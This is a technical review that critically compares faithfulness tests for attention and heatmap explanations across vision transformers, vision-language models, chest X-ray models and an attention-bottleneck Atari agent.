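Wu and colleagues weight the pairs this way because a large difference between two groups' heatmap values is a stronger claim about their relative importance than a small one. The usual rescaling to values between 0 and 1 doesn't affect SaCo, but squaring the values does. If each group were a single patch, the totals would become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and SaCo would rise to 0.77, even though the patches would keep the same order and so the same deletion score. SaCo also doesn't account for the size of the effects. If removing A lowered the probability by 0.11 instead of 0.20, the score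 would still be 0.6.

Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three vision transformers and three image collections, and compared SaCo with four common metrics that delete pixels cumulatively. On those four metrics, random heatmaps did about as well as the advanced methods and sometimes beat Transformer Attribution. In one photograph of a bird, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by Transformer Attribution, by raw attention or at random. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the original, came first on the three metrics that delete the highest-ranked pixels first and last on the one that starts with the lowest-ranked pixels.

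SaCo gives random heatmaps a score near zero, as its design guarantees on average. The table shows its scores for attention-based methods on ImageNet. The fourth row is the 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues that multiplies attention by gradients in every layer.

| Heatmap | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
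| Transformer Attribution | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With ten groups, adding gradients to last-layer attention raised its score from 0.18 to 0.38, but combining layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25. This agrees with Chefer and colleagues' deletion results.

The ranking depends on the size of the groups removed as well as on what replaces them. ATTCAT, another attention-based method, is level with raw attention when each group covers a fifth of the image. When each group covers a twentieth, ATTCAT clearly beats Transformer Attribution and is almost level with the best method.

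Cumulative deletion can still be useful despite SaCo's results. On the MRI scans, deletion with attention masking easily distinguished the better heatmaps from a random order, so the replacement pixels may have caused some of the failures that Wu and colleagues found. SaCo also fills the gaps with an average colour, though only one group at a time. Because it never removes two groups together, it can more easily miss duplicated evidence, such as a bird's two wings.

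### The faithfulness violation test

A region can affect the output strongly by lowering the model's confidence in its answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check whether a heatmap gets this direction right. They take the region x* with the largest weight w, ignoring signs, remove it, and measure the change in the probability of the predicted answer:

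$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{violation if } w(x^*)\,\Delta C<0$$

Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention fails whenever removing the top region makes the model more confident. The table gives the percentage of violations for two text tasks and for models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers averaged the results over three ways of removing a word or image region to reduce the influence of any one method.

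| Weight used in the explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

For the picture questions, the region with the most attention counted against the model's answer in 40% of cases. The middle rows suggest that gradients help in two ways. Multiplying by the size of the gradient keeps every weight positive but can move a region with more influence on the answer to the top. Multiplying by the sign can show that a region counts against the answer. Either change alone removes part of the problem, and using both removes most of it.

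Liu and colleagues found that other faithfulness metrics gave explanations that failed the violation test almost the same scores as those that passed. Those metrics remove many regions, so a wrong sign on the top-ranked region has little influence on the result. The violation test checks only one region, and it counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one. The experiments also didn't include vision transformers that classify images, so these percentages don't apply directly to those models.

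### Photographs and wafers

Two benchmarks from 2026 give very different results for rollout. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Rollout could run only on ViT-B/16. Slightly altering the image changed rollout's maps less than any other method's, but its maps were nearly flat. The brightest point fell inside a box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point and 93% for Grad-CAM.

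Rollout also had the lowest faithfulness estimate of the 13 methods on that network, −0.12. This score measures how well the heatmap values agree with the changes in output when pixels are removed. The score is hard to rely on, because Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on the convolutional network but −0.09 on MaxViT, a transformer. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it, so pixels that counted against a class were counted as evidence for it. This may have put methods that produce signed values at a disadvantage.

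A related metric, faithfulness correlation, could not distinguish the methods. The methods' average scores lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for individual images typically varied by about 0.23. Each trial changed 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so the effect on the output may have been too small to measure reliably. The researchers also ran 20 trials per image instead of the usual 100.

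Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognise defects on semiconductor wafers. Each image is a 64 by 64 grid marking working chips, faulty chips and the background. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for the other three networks. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better. The first column averages three training runs, and the others come from a single run.

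| Network and heatmap | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | Blur fill | RISE, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | – | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With deleted pixels set to zero, rollout scored less than half as high as any Grad-CAM map. The ranking stayed the same on 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so the gap isn't explained by ViT-Tiny being the worst classifier. The Grad-CAM maps for the two convolutional networks did no better than chance. For ResNet18, Grad-CAM highlighted almost the same corner on every wafer.

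When Jia and colleagues blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 ranked first and rollout lost its advantage. Neither replacement is neutral. Setting pixels to zero leaves holes that no real wafer has, because zero is the code for the area outside the wafer. Blurring mixes a faulty chip with its neighbours, which may also be faulty, so part of the defect can remain.

The size of the regions may also have favoured rollout. ViT-Tiny has patches of 4 by 4 pixels, whereas Swin-Tiny's last layer divides the wafer into only four squares. A Grad-CAM map from that layer can't pick out a small defect, however well it reflects the network.

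The RISE column shows results for a heatmap method by Petsiuk and colleagues that hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records which visible parts coincide with a high class probability. RISE did well on all four networks, and Jia and colleagues infer that the gap in the first column comes from the heatmap methods rather than from what the networks learned. But RISE hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the deletion test does here, so it had a built-in advantage.

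Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products, using networks already trained on ImageNet. Rollout now had the worst deletion score of the four networks' own methods, 0.770, while Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best, 0.413. This fits the ImageNet benchmark better than the wafer result does, and suggests that rollout's earlier success depended on the wafers, the zero fill, or both. Rollout's maps still overlapped best with the marked defects, so it located defects well despite its poor deletion score.

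### Comparing scores across models

Deletion scores from different models are not on a common scale. Suppose one network starts with a confidence of 0.95 and another with 0.60, and both confidences fall to zero in a straight line as pixels are removed. The areas under the curves are 0.475 and 0.30, although the two heatmaps are equally good at finding important pixels. Networks can also differ in how badly a particular replacement for the removed pixels disturbs them.

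A random order on the same network gives a better reference point. In the wafer study, the three available random scores range from 0.480 to 0.508, so zero fill seems to damage those networks about equally. Rollout's score on ViT-Tiny is less than half the random score, while Grad-CAM's scores on the convolutional networks are close to their random scores. This supports the claim that rollout identified pixels that mattered to ViT-Tiny under zero fill, but it doesn't show that vision transformers are easier to explain than convolutional networks.

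It is better to compare two heatmap methods on the same network. On ViT-Tiny, Jia and colleagues report scores of 0.211 for rollout, 0.367 for last-layer attention and 0.492 for Grad-CAM. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports the opposite order for rollout and Grad-CAM on its MRI model.

The Grad-CAM result for ViT-Tiny may be a technical artefact. A published example shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this network. Nishankar and colleagues explain that the classifier in their ViT-B/16 uses only the class token, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient. They apply Grad-CAM at the input to the last transformer block instead. If Jia and colleagues used the final patch tokens, their 0.492 would be the score of a blank map.

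Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each network by how often the heatmap's brightest point fell on the object, then compared the rankings. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35. It was only 0.17 between the convolutional network and the larger of two EfficientViT models. A method's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

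### Faithfulness scores beside human gaze

*There is More to Attention* measured both faithfulness and agreement with people for a filtered version of rollout called RFEM. Unlike ordinary rollout, RFEM multiplies the layers separately for each head h. It then keeps only the values that satisfy

$$\hat A_h(i,j)\ge\mu_h+K\sigma_h$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of that head's values and K sets how strict the filter is. Values that pass become 1 and the rest become 0. RFEM adds up the filtered maps, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A second version, RFEM-Class, multiplies the attention weights by gradients first.

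The researchers used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, with records of where people looked while identifying the architectural style. They also used 1,000 everyday scenes from SALICON, with records of where people pointed with a mouse. The human scores in the table measure how well a heatmap separates the places people looked at or pointed to from the rest of the image. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

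| Heatmap | Buildings: match with people | Buildings: deletion | Scenes: match with people | Scenes: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.702 | 0.345 | 0.570 | 0.324 |
| RFEM | 0.773 | 0.323 | 0.581 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.807 | 0.282 | 0.610 | 0.321 |
| AttnLRP | 0.615 | 0.315 | 0.494 | 0.312 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.573 | 0.414 | 0.498 | 0.324 |

On the buildings, RFEM-Class did best on both measures. On the scenes, AttnLRP had the best deletion score even though its match with people was no better than chance. But correlating whole maps to measure human agreement gave AttnLRP a score of 0.673, almost the same as RFEM-Class at 0.676. The faithfulness measures also differed on the scenes, where RFEM-Class did best in a test that compares deletion from the top of the ranking with deletion from the bottom.

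Gaze is an indirect measure of plausibility, since it records where people look rather than which heatmap they find convincing. People also tend to look near the centre of a picture, where photographers usually put the subject. The researchers included a blob in the centre as a baseline for the two-way deletion test, and it easily beat a random map on ImageNet. Their tables of human agreement have no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of the match between heatmaps and gaze comes from the subject's position.

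On the everyday scenes, filtering made rollout's maps more like the human ones without making them measurably more faithful. The score for overlap with the human maps rose from 0.647 to 0.704, while the deletion score barely changed, from 0.324 to 0.323.

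## Attention and correct answers in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Many people treat a sharp attention heatmap as a reason to trust that answer. If the question is "Is there a dog?", a "yes" seems well founded when the heatmap has one tight spot on the dog, and more like a guess when the heatmap is scattered. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing the heatmaps of right and wrong answers, and by hiding the parts of the picture where the heatmap is bright to check whether the answer changes.

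### From question to heatmap

In LLaVA-1.5, the image encoder supplies 576 visual tokens, one per image patch, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, every layer updates the state at the last position in the sequence by attending to the earlier tokens, both words and patches. The model uses the final state at that position to compute a probability for every possible next token, such as "Yes" or "No".

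A heatmap for an answer shows the answer position's attention weights on the image patches but leaves out its weights on words. If the software rescales the patch weights to sum to 1, a position that puts only 10% of its attention on the image can have the same heatmap as one that puts all its attention there.

### Sharp maps and wrong answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether sharp attention goes with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They used 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended ones. For each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and over the tokens of the answer, and then measured how spread out it was by its entropy:

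$$H=-\sum_{s} m_s\log m_s$$

Here $m_s$ is the share of attention on patch $s$. The entropy is 0 when one patch has all the attention, and about 6.4 when 576 patches share it equally. A second measure is the number of separate bright spots on the map, not counting the first spot.

Neither measure was related to correctness. Over the 3,090 questions, the correlation was 0.001 for the number of extra spots and −0.012 for entropy. The 95% confidence intervals exclude any correlation stronger than 0.05 in either direction.

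When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, however, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They give no figure for Qwen2-VL. They also give none for masking 30% of the patches at random, so part of the drop may come from losing nearly a third of the picture.

A second paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports the same experiments, so it doesn't count as a replication. It has the same first author, code, 3,090 questions, correlations and masking results.

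The two results are compatible because the correlation is measured across different questions, while masking tests the same questions with and without some of the image patches. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with sharp attention on 50 and scattered attention on the other 50, and gets 35 right in each group. After masking, it gets 30 right in each group. Accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60%, so the masked patches mattered, but sharpness did not predict which answers were right.

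A model can also attend to the right parts of an image and still answer incorrectly because later layers process the information incorrectly. In one picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three separate spots, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. Some questions don't need focused attention. About 22% of LLaVA's correct answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?"

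In another case, PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although the collar was clearly visible and the model's attention was highly concentrated. Mann and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the states of earlier layers. "Yes" became more likely through the first ten layers, but that gain was gone by layer 14.

The paper describes PaliGemma's attention as being on the dog, but the map's entropy was only 0.321, which requires a single patch to hold at least 72% of the attention. That patch could be an attention sink, and the paper doesn't report checking for sinks. Both measures also describe only the shape of a map, not where in the image the attention falls, so the near-zero correlations don't show whether attention on the right object predicts a correct answer.

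Some evidence suggests that the location of attention matters. Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on LLaVA's complete attention maps from all 32 layers to predict whether its POPE answers were correct. The classifier's AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.5 for chance. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The next table gives the AUROC for other signals.

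| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer given | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on one layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

In two of the models, the hidden state (the vector that a layer passes on) predicts correctness far better than attention does. This result seems to depend on the layer or the type of classifier, because a linear classifier on LLaVA's last layer scored only 0.620. A good predictor is also not necessarily a cause. Switching off the five neurons in LLaVA's layer 31 that a classifier relied on most reduced the number of correct answers by a net four out of 200, though switching off five random neurons did not reduce it.

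### Attention on the right evidence

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined where models' attention falls, using questions for which people had drawn boxes around the part of the picture that contains the answer, such as a line on a scanned receipt. The early layers showed no clear focus on any region. In the deeper layers, patches inside the boxes got much more attention than other patches, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

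Attention to the evidence is different from concentrated attention. Mann and colleagues found that LLaVA's attention becomes concentrated as early as layer 2, well before the layers where Liu and colleagues found it directed at the evidence.

The wrong answers included refusals and invented details. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits learned from text override the picture, and that models make poor use of evidence surrounded by irrelevant material. They base both suggestions mainly on earlier research and did not test them separately.

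The evidence doesn't fully support the word "seeing" in the title, because a heavily weighted token may have a short value vector or may have lost the detail needed to answer the question.

Liu and colleagues also used the attention maps to improve the answers. With about 100 annotated examples, they picked the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes. For each new question, they averaged these layers' maps, removed isolated bright patches, smoothed the result and darkened the low-attention parts of the picture by up to half. The model then answered again using the altered picture. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 4.6 to 6.5 points in two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3.

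It also rose in LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, although the attention used for those models came from Qwen2.5-VL. As with DINO's squares, this result shows that the maps locate useful regions, but it doesn't show what the answering model originally relied on.

### Three tests on chest X-rays

In medicine, a heatmap over the heart can make a diagnosis of an enlarged heart look well supported. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested such maps on three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and on LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL. Two of the MedGemma versions had extra training to answer more consistently when a question is rephrased. The controls were two ordinary X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, which have no attention maps, so their heatmaps came from Grad-CAM.

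The first test compared the attention inside a radiologist's box with that inside control boxes on 637 X-rays. For the basic MedGemma, the radiologist's box had the lowest coverage, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for the same box shifted, 0.052 for a random box far away and 0.048 for a box of random size. The other versions of MedGemma showed the same pattern.

The second test used 643 X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the abnormality more exactly. No vision-language heatmap had more than 22% of its total intensity inside the outline. Extra training raised the share of MedGemma's attention maps with their brightest point inside the outline from 7.2% to 42.9%.

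In the third test, the researchers covered each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the resulting map of effects with the attention map by rank correlation.

| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Attention inside the radiologist's box (%) | Effect inside the box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | −0.098 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
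| MedGemma, a few layers retrained | −0.050 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, patches with more attention had slightly less effect on the answer. Only LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation between attention and effect, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost no effect to correlate with. In MedGemma, the effects were more concentrated in the radiologist's box than the attention was, so the model seems to use the relevant anatomy more than its heatmap suggests.

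Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the classifiers passed all three tests while every vision-language model failed at least one. But the only results they report for the two classifiers are from the outline test, plus an insertion and deletion test for DenseNet. To pass the outline test, heatmaps had to do better than shuffled ones, and some MedGemma maps did that too. One classifier put 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outlines, slightly less than the best vision-language map, at 21.4%. The classifier results therefore show that the outline test can detect a well-placed heatmap, but they don't contrast strongly with the vision-language results.

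On a second collection of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06, so the negative correlations do not hold for all X-ray collections. Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears in several patches, because an abnormality larger than one patch remains partly visible. Still, in both collections, MedGemma's attention was far from ranking the patches by their effect.

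The paper also examines CheXagent, a specialised X-ray model whose attention the researchers could not extract. Instead, they covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. Covering the box had a clearly larger effect on one collection of X-rays, but not a measurably larger one on the other. A model can therefore rely on the right region even when there is no heatmap to show it, and this reliance can vary with the data.

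### A map that passes the masking test

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports a much better result for attention. Its system, DLR, adds a small attention module to Qwen3-VL. The model first writes a premise, which is a statement or sub-question to check against the picture. The module uses the premise to attend to the picture and condenses the result into 32 vectors. The model then uses these vectors to write a rationale, and repeats the cycle as needed before answering.

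Zhu and colleagues masked the regions that received the most attention from this module and tested DLR on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine visual detail. Accuracy fell 47.3 points, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1 points. Because it includes this control, the experiment gives stronger evidence than the masking experiments on LLaVA and PaliGemma that the map picks out regions the answers depend on.

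But DLR's design doesn't force visual information through the module. The probability of a rationale r is

$$P(r\mid I,q,\mathcal{H},p,\mathbf{z})$$

where I is the picture, q the question, H the earlier text, p the premise and z the module's 32 vectors. The picture appears in the formula separately from z, so the language model can still attend to the ordinary image tokens. Masking a region of the picture removes it from both routes. The test therefore shows that the whole system needs these regions, but it can't show whether the information arrives through the attention on the map. To find out, one could hide the regions from the module alone and leave the ordinary image tokens intact.

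Training also helps guide DLR's attention to the right place. When DLR answers a training question correctly, it gets an extra reward if its attention resembles a map from another vision-language model that locates whatever the premise mentions. If a question asks about one small object, covering that object will ruin the answer whichever method located it, and random masks will usually miss it. Zhu and colleagues did not test masks over the other model's top regions, a comparison that would show whether DLR's attention adds anything beyond locating the object.

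### Building a map from the answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) locates an object in a picture using the model's answers instead of its attention weights. It cuts the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the object is in it. Each square's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for covering each square in turn. Since the method needs only the probabilities of two answers, it also works on closed models that provide them.

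Covering a square tests whether the model needs it when the rest of the picture is visible. Showing a strip alone tests whether that strip is sufficient, so this test can show the strip's importance even if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the picture.

In a deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B, *AnswerMap* greyed out an eighth of each picture and counted how many previously correct answers changed. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

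| How the deleted region was chosen | TextVQA (% changed) | GQA (% changed) |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Covering one square at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| At random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The attention map beats random choice on TextVQA but not on GQA. AnswerMap does best, but its lead over covering squares shrinks to less than one point on the three other models tested, so its main advantage there is that it needs less computation.

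A second test had the model point at the object in question. AnswerMap ranked the square the model pointed to above a random square 82% of the time, compared with 38% for the best attention layer. This result is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding of deep layers whose attention fell on the evidence. But the two studies used different models and questions, and Liu and colleagues also selected layers using annotated examples and removed isolated bright patches, some of which may have been sinks.

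If two matching objects are in different rows and columns, AnswerMap also highlights the two empty squares where those rows and columns cross. The method also gives the model narrow strips, which are unusual inputs, and the model answers "Is it in this strip?" instead of the user's question. The map therefore shows where the model recognises something relevant, which may differ from what produced its original answer. The deletion test links the highlighted areas to that answer.

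The highest value on the map also helps to identify false answers. Qwen3-VL-4B gave 4,006 "yes" answers to POPE's questions about whether an object was present, and 223 of them were wrong. The map's highest value separated the correct "yes" answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.833. Mann and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.50 for the sharpness of attention on POPE, though they used other models and included "no" answers.

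## An Atari agent that sees only through attention

In the DLR system, the language model can use the ordinary image tokens as well as the attention module's output, so a heatmap of that module may miss much of what the model used. An attention bottleneck removes the other routes. The part of the model that selects actions gets visual information only as a weighted average, and the heatmap shows the weights. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent like this for 57 Atari games and claim that its attention allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent to select its actions".

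### From the screen to four answers

At each step, the agent receives a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. A convolutional network slides small windows over the frame and computes a set of features at each window position. A recurrent layer called a ConvLSTM combines these features with what it has stored from earlier frames and outputs a grid of 27 by 20 cells, with 128 numbers in each.

The agent splits these 128 numbers into a key of 8 and a value of 120. It then appends the same 64 numbers to both. These encode the cell's position on the grid and never change. Each one is a product of two waves, one along the height of the grid and one along the width, for example

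$$S_{i,j}=\cos\left(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\right)$$

for the cell in row i and column j of a grid with height h and width w. The numbers u and v set the frequencies.

Another recurrent network, an LSTM, acts as the agent's memory and chooses its moves. A small network turns the LSTM's state from the previous step into four queries, one for each attention head. Each query has 72 entries, the same number as a key with its position code. Each head compares its query with all 540 keys in the usual way, and Mott and colleagues call the resulting weighted sum of values the head's answer. Another small network combines the four answers and four queries with the previous action and reward, and passes the result to the LSTM. The LSTM then outputs the probabilities of the joystick moves and an estimate of future reward (the value estimate). The queries can't depend on the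 current frame because they come from the LSTM's previous state, but the attention map still depends on the frame through the keys.

The grid holds 69,120 numbers (27 × 20 × 128), but the four answers contain only 736 (4 × 184). The sum also discards the arrangement of the cells, so without a position code the LSTM would have trouble telling where anything is. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) tried a similar sum without a position code, and the agent's average score fell in all six games they tested. They suspect the sum lost the positions of objects such as the ball and paddle in Breakout. It also made the network about seven times smaller, which may have contributed to the lower scores.

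A head that spread its attention evenly would take only 1/540 of its answer from each cell. Mott and colleagues told the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers that such averaging blurs local information. But they also point out in the paper that the network can reduce the blurring by using different channels for different information, so a head with a spread-out map can still transmit quite specific information. If one channel is active only for ghosts, for instance, even an evenly weighted sum would show that there is a ghost on the screen.

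### "What" and "where"

Because a key consists of content and a position code, the score of each cell has two parts:

$$q\cdot K_{i,j}=\underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{8}q_c\,K_{i,j,c}}_{\text{what}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{64}q_{8+c}\,S_{i,j,c}}_{\text{where}}$$

The agent can search for ghosts anywhere by using a query with zeros in its position entries, and the position code in the answer gives their location. If the content entries are zero instead, the agent can inspect a fixed place, and the content of the answer describes what is there. A query can also combine content and position, as in the following invented query for ghosts on the left, which uses only three cells to keep the sums short.

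| Cell | What | Where | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost on the left | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.844 |
| Ghost on the right | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.114 |
| Empty corridor on the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.042 |

Mott and colleagues colour a cell red when "what" is larger than "where" and blue when it is smaller, and they use stronger colours for cells that get more attention. In Enduro, a racing game, one head scans the horizon with a mixed query, and its cells turn red once it tracks a car. Another head is mostly blue and stays on the road ahead of the player.

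These colours are less reliable than the weights. Adding 10 to every "where" score in the table would turn all three cells blue but leave the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between cells. A fairer comparison would first subtract the average "what" and "where" scores over the grid.

### Different maps with the same answer

Brunner and colleagues' formula for interchangeable attention weights also applies here. There are 540 cells and each value vector has 184 numbers, so a head's weights can change in at least 540 − 184 − 1 = 355 independent directions without changing its output.

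However, the position code limits what these changes can look like. The code is part of every value, so 64 numbers in the answer are sums of its waves over the grid, weighted by the attention map, and they describe the map's coarse shape. Two maps with the same answer must agree on all 64, so one can't be bright only on the left of the screen and the other only on the right, though they can differ in finer detail. This is an advantage over an ordinary vision transformer, whose value vectors don't have to include a fixed position code.

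### How well the agent plays

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and compared it with two agents that use a deeper convolutional network without attention. Scores are human-normalised, so 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

| Agent | Median over 57 games (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, no memory | 284.5 | 1479.5 |
| No attention, LSTM memory | 45.0 | 1222.0 |
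| Attention bottleneck | 407.1 | 1649.0 |

The agent with memory but no attention is a weak baseline because it barely learned some of the games. In Pong, it scored 2%, while both other agents scored 118%. The attention agent also did badly in some games, scoring 12% in Chopper Command and 2% in Battle Zone, where the agent without memory scored 5,885% and 152%. The table shows that an agent with a bottleneck can play many games well, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is the reason, since the agents differ in several ways.

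A more controlled comparison changed only how the agent computes its attention. One version learned four fixed queries that don't depend on the agent's memory. The other had no queries and based each cell's weight on the length of its key.

| Game | Queries from memory (%) | Fixed queries (%) | Weights from key length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 3,513 | 1,798 | 2,395 |
| Berzerk | 1,154 | 285 | 334 |
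| Amidar | 904 | 226 | 548 |
| Asteroids | 541 | 88 | 126 |
| Ms. Pacman | 414 | 198 | 200 |
| Enduro | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| Seaquest | 28 | 1,436 | 49 |

The median score is 541% with queries from memory and about 275% for each alternative. Mott and colleagues report that removing the memory-based queries significantly reduced performance in six of the seven games. In the final scores, performance fell in only five, since Enduro is a tie and fixed queries did far better in Seaquest. Mott and colleagues suggest that Seaquest's enemies follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. But the same design scored 547% in Seaquest in the main comparison, so its result there may depend heavily on the training run.

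A NeurIPS reviewer noted that queries from memory could help in two ways, by reflecting the state of the whole game and by changing over time. Mott and colleagues replied that the first must be responsible for the benefit, because the ConvLSTM already allows attention to change over time in the other two versions. Their argument is reasonable, but the ConvLSTM passes information only between neighbouring cells, so it cannot fully replace queries that change.

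The comparison is evidence that the source of the queries matters for learning to play. But it is between separately trained networks, like the experiments that copied attention between vision transformers, so it doesn't test whether a particular attention map explains a particular move.

### Tracking, scanning and trip wires

Mott and colleagues overlaid each head's attention weights on the game frames. In most games, some heads follow the player's character, enemies, power-ups or the score display.

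In Ms. Pacman and Alien, bright paths run from the player's character along the maze's corridors. Mott and colleagues interpret these as a search through possible routes. They observe that when a ghost is on one path, the agent produces or follows another.

They also describe "trip wires", which are places the agent attends to before something arrives there. In Space Invaders, two bright spots move with the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moves away when a bullet crosses one of them. In Breakout, attention is spread out around the ball at first and then narrows to a point on its path. The paddle moves towards the ball when it reaches that point.

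Saying that a head follows the ball only describes where it attends. The trip-wire account also makes a causal claim, that the ball's arrival at the bright spot triggers the move. The agent might instead track the ball all along and happen to move when it reaches the spot. To tell these apart, an experimenter could set the attention weights at the spot to zero just before the ball arrives, or make the ball cross it at an unusual time. Mott and colleagues report neither experiment, and they acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that such accounts of game-playing agents are often unfalsifiable.

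### The pasted fish

In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots at enemy fish. Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the frames at the start of an episode, coming from the left, which never happened in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The shot couldn't destroy the fish, which existed only in the image and not in the game, so the agent turned back and fired again.

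This is good evidence that the agent's moves depend on the fish, at least in this episode, because an agent that had memorised a fixed series of moves would have ignored it. One reviewer called the test "extremely convincing", and it supports the claim that the agent can react to unfamiliar situations.

The test is weaker evidence about the attention map, because an agent without attention might also shoot at the fish, and Mott and colleagues did not test one. They also showed only one sequence of frames and gave no success rate over many episodes. A further experiment could leave the fish in the image but block the attention weights on the cells around it. If the agent then ignored the fish, this would show that its reaction depends on the attention in the heatmap.

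### The blur test

Mott and colleagues next compared the attention maps with a saliency method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). This method blurs a small area of the frame and measures how much the agent's output changes. With π for the probabilities of the moves, X for the frame and $X'_{i,j}$ for the frame blurred around one point, the score is

$$S_\pi(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\pi(X'_{i,j})-\pi(X)\rVert^2$$

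If blurring changes the probabilities for left, right and up from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the score is 0.16. Repeating this at every pixel gives a heatmap. A second version of the score uses the change in the value estimate instead.

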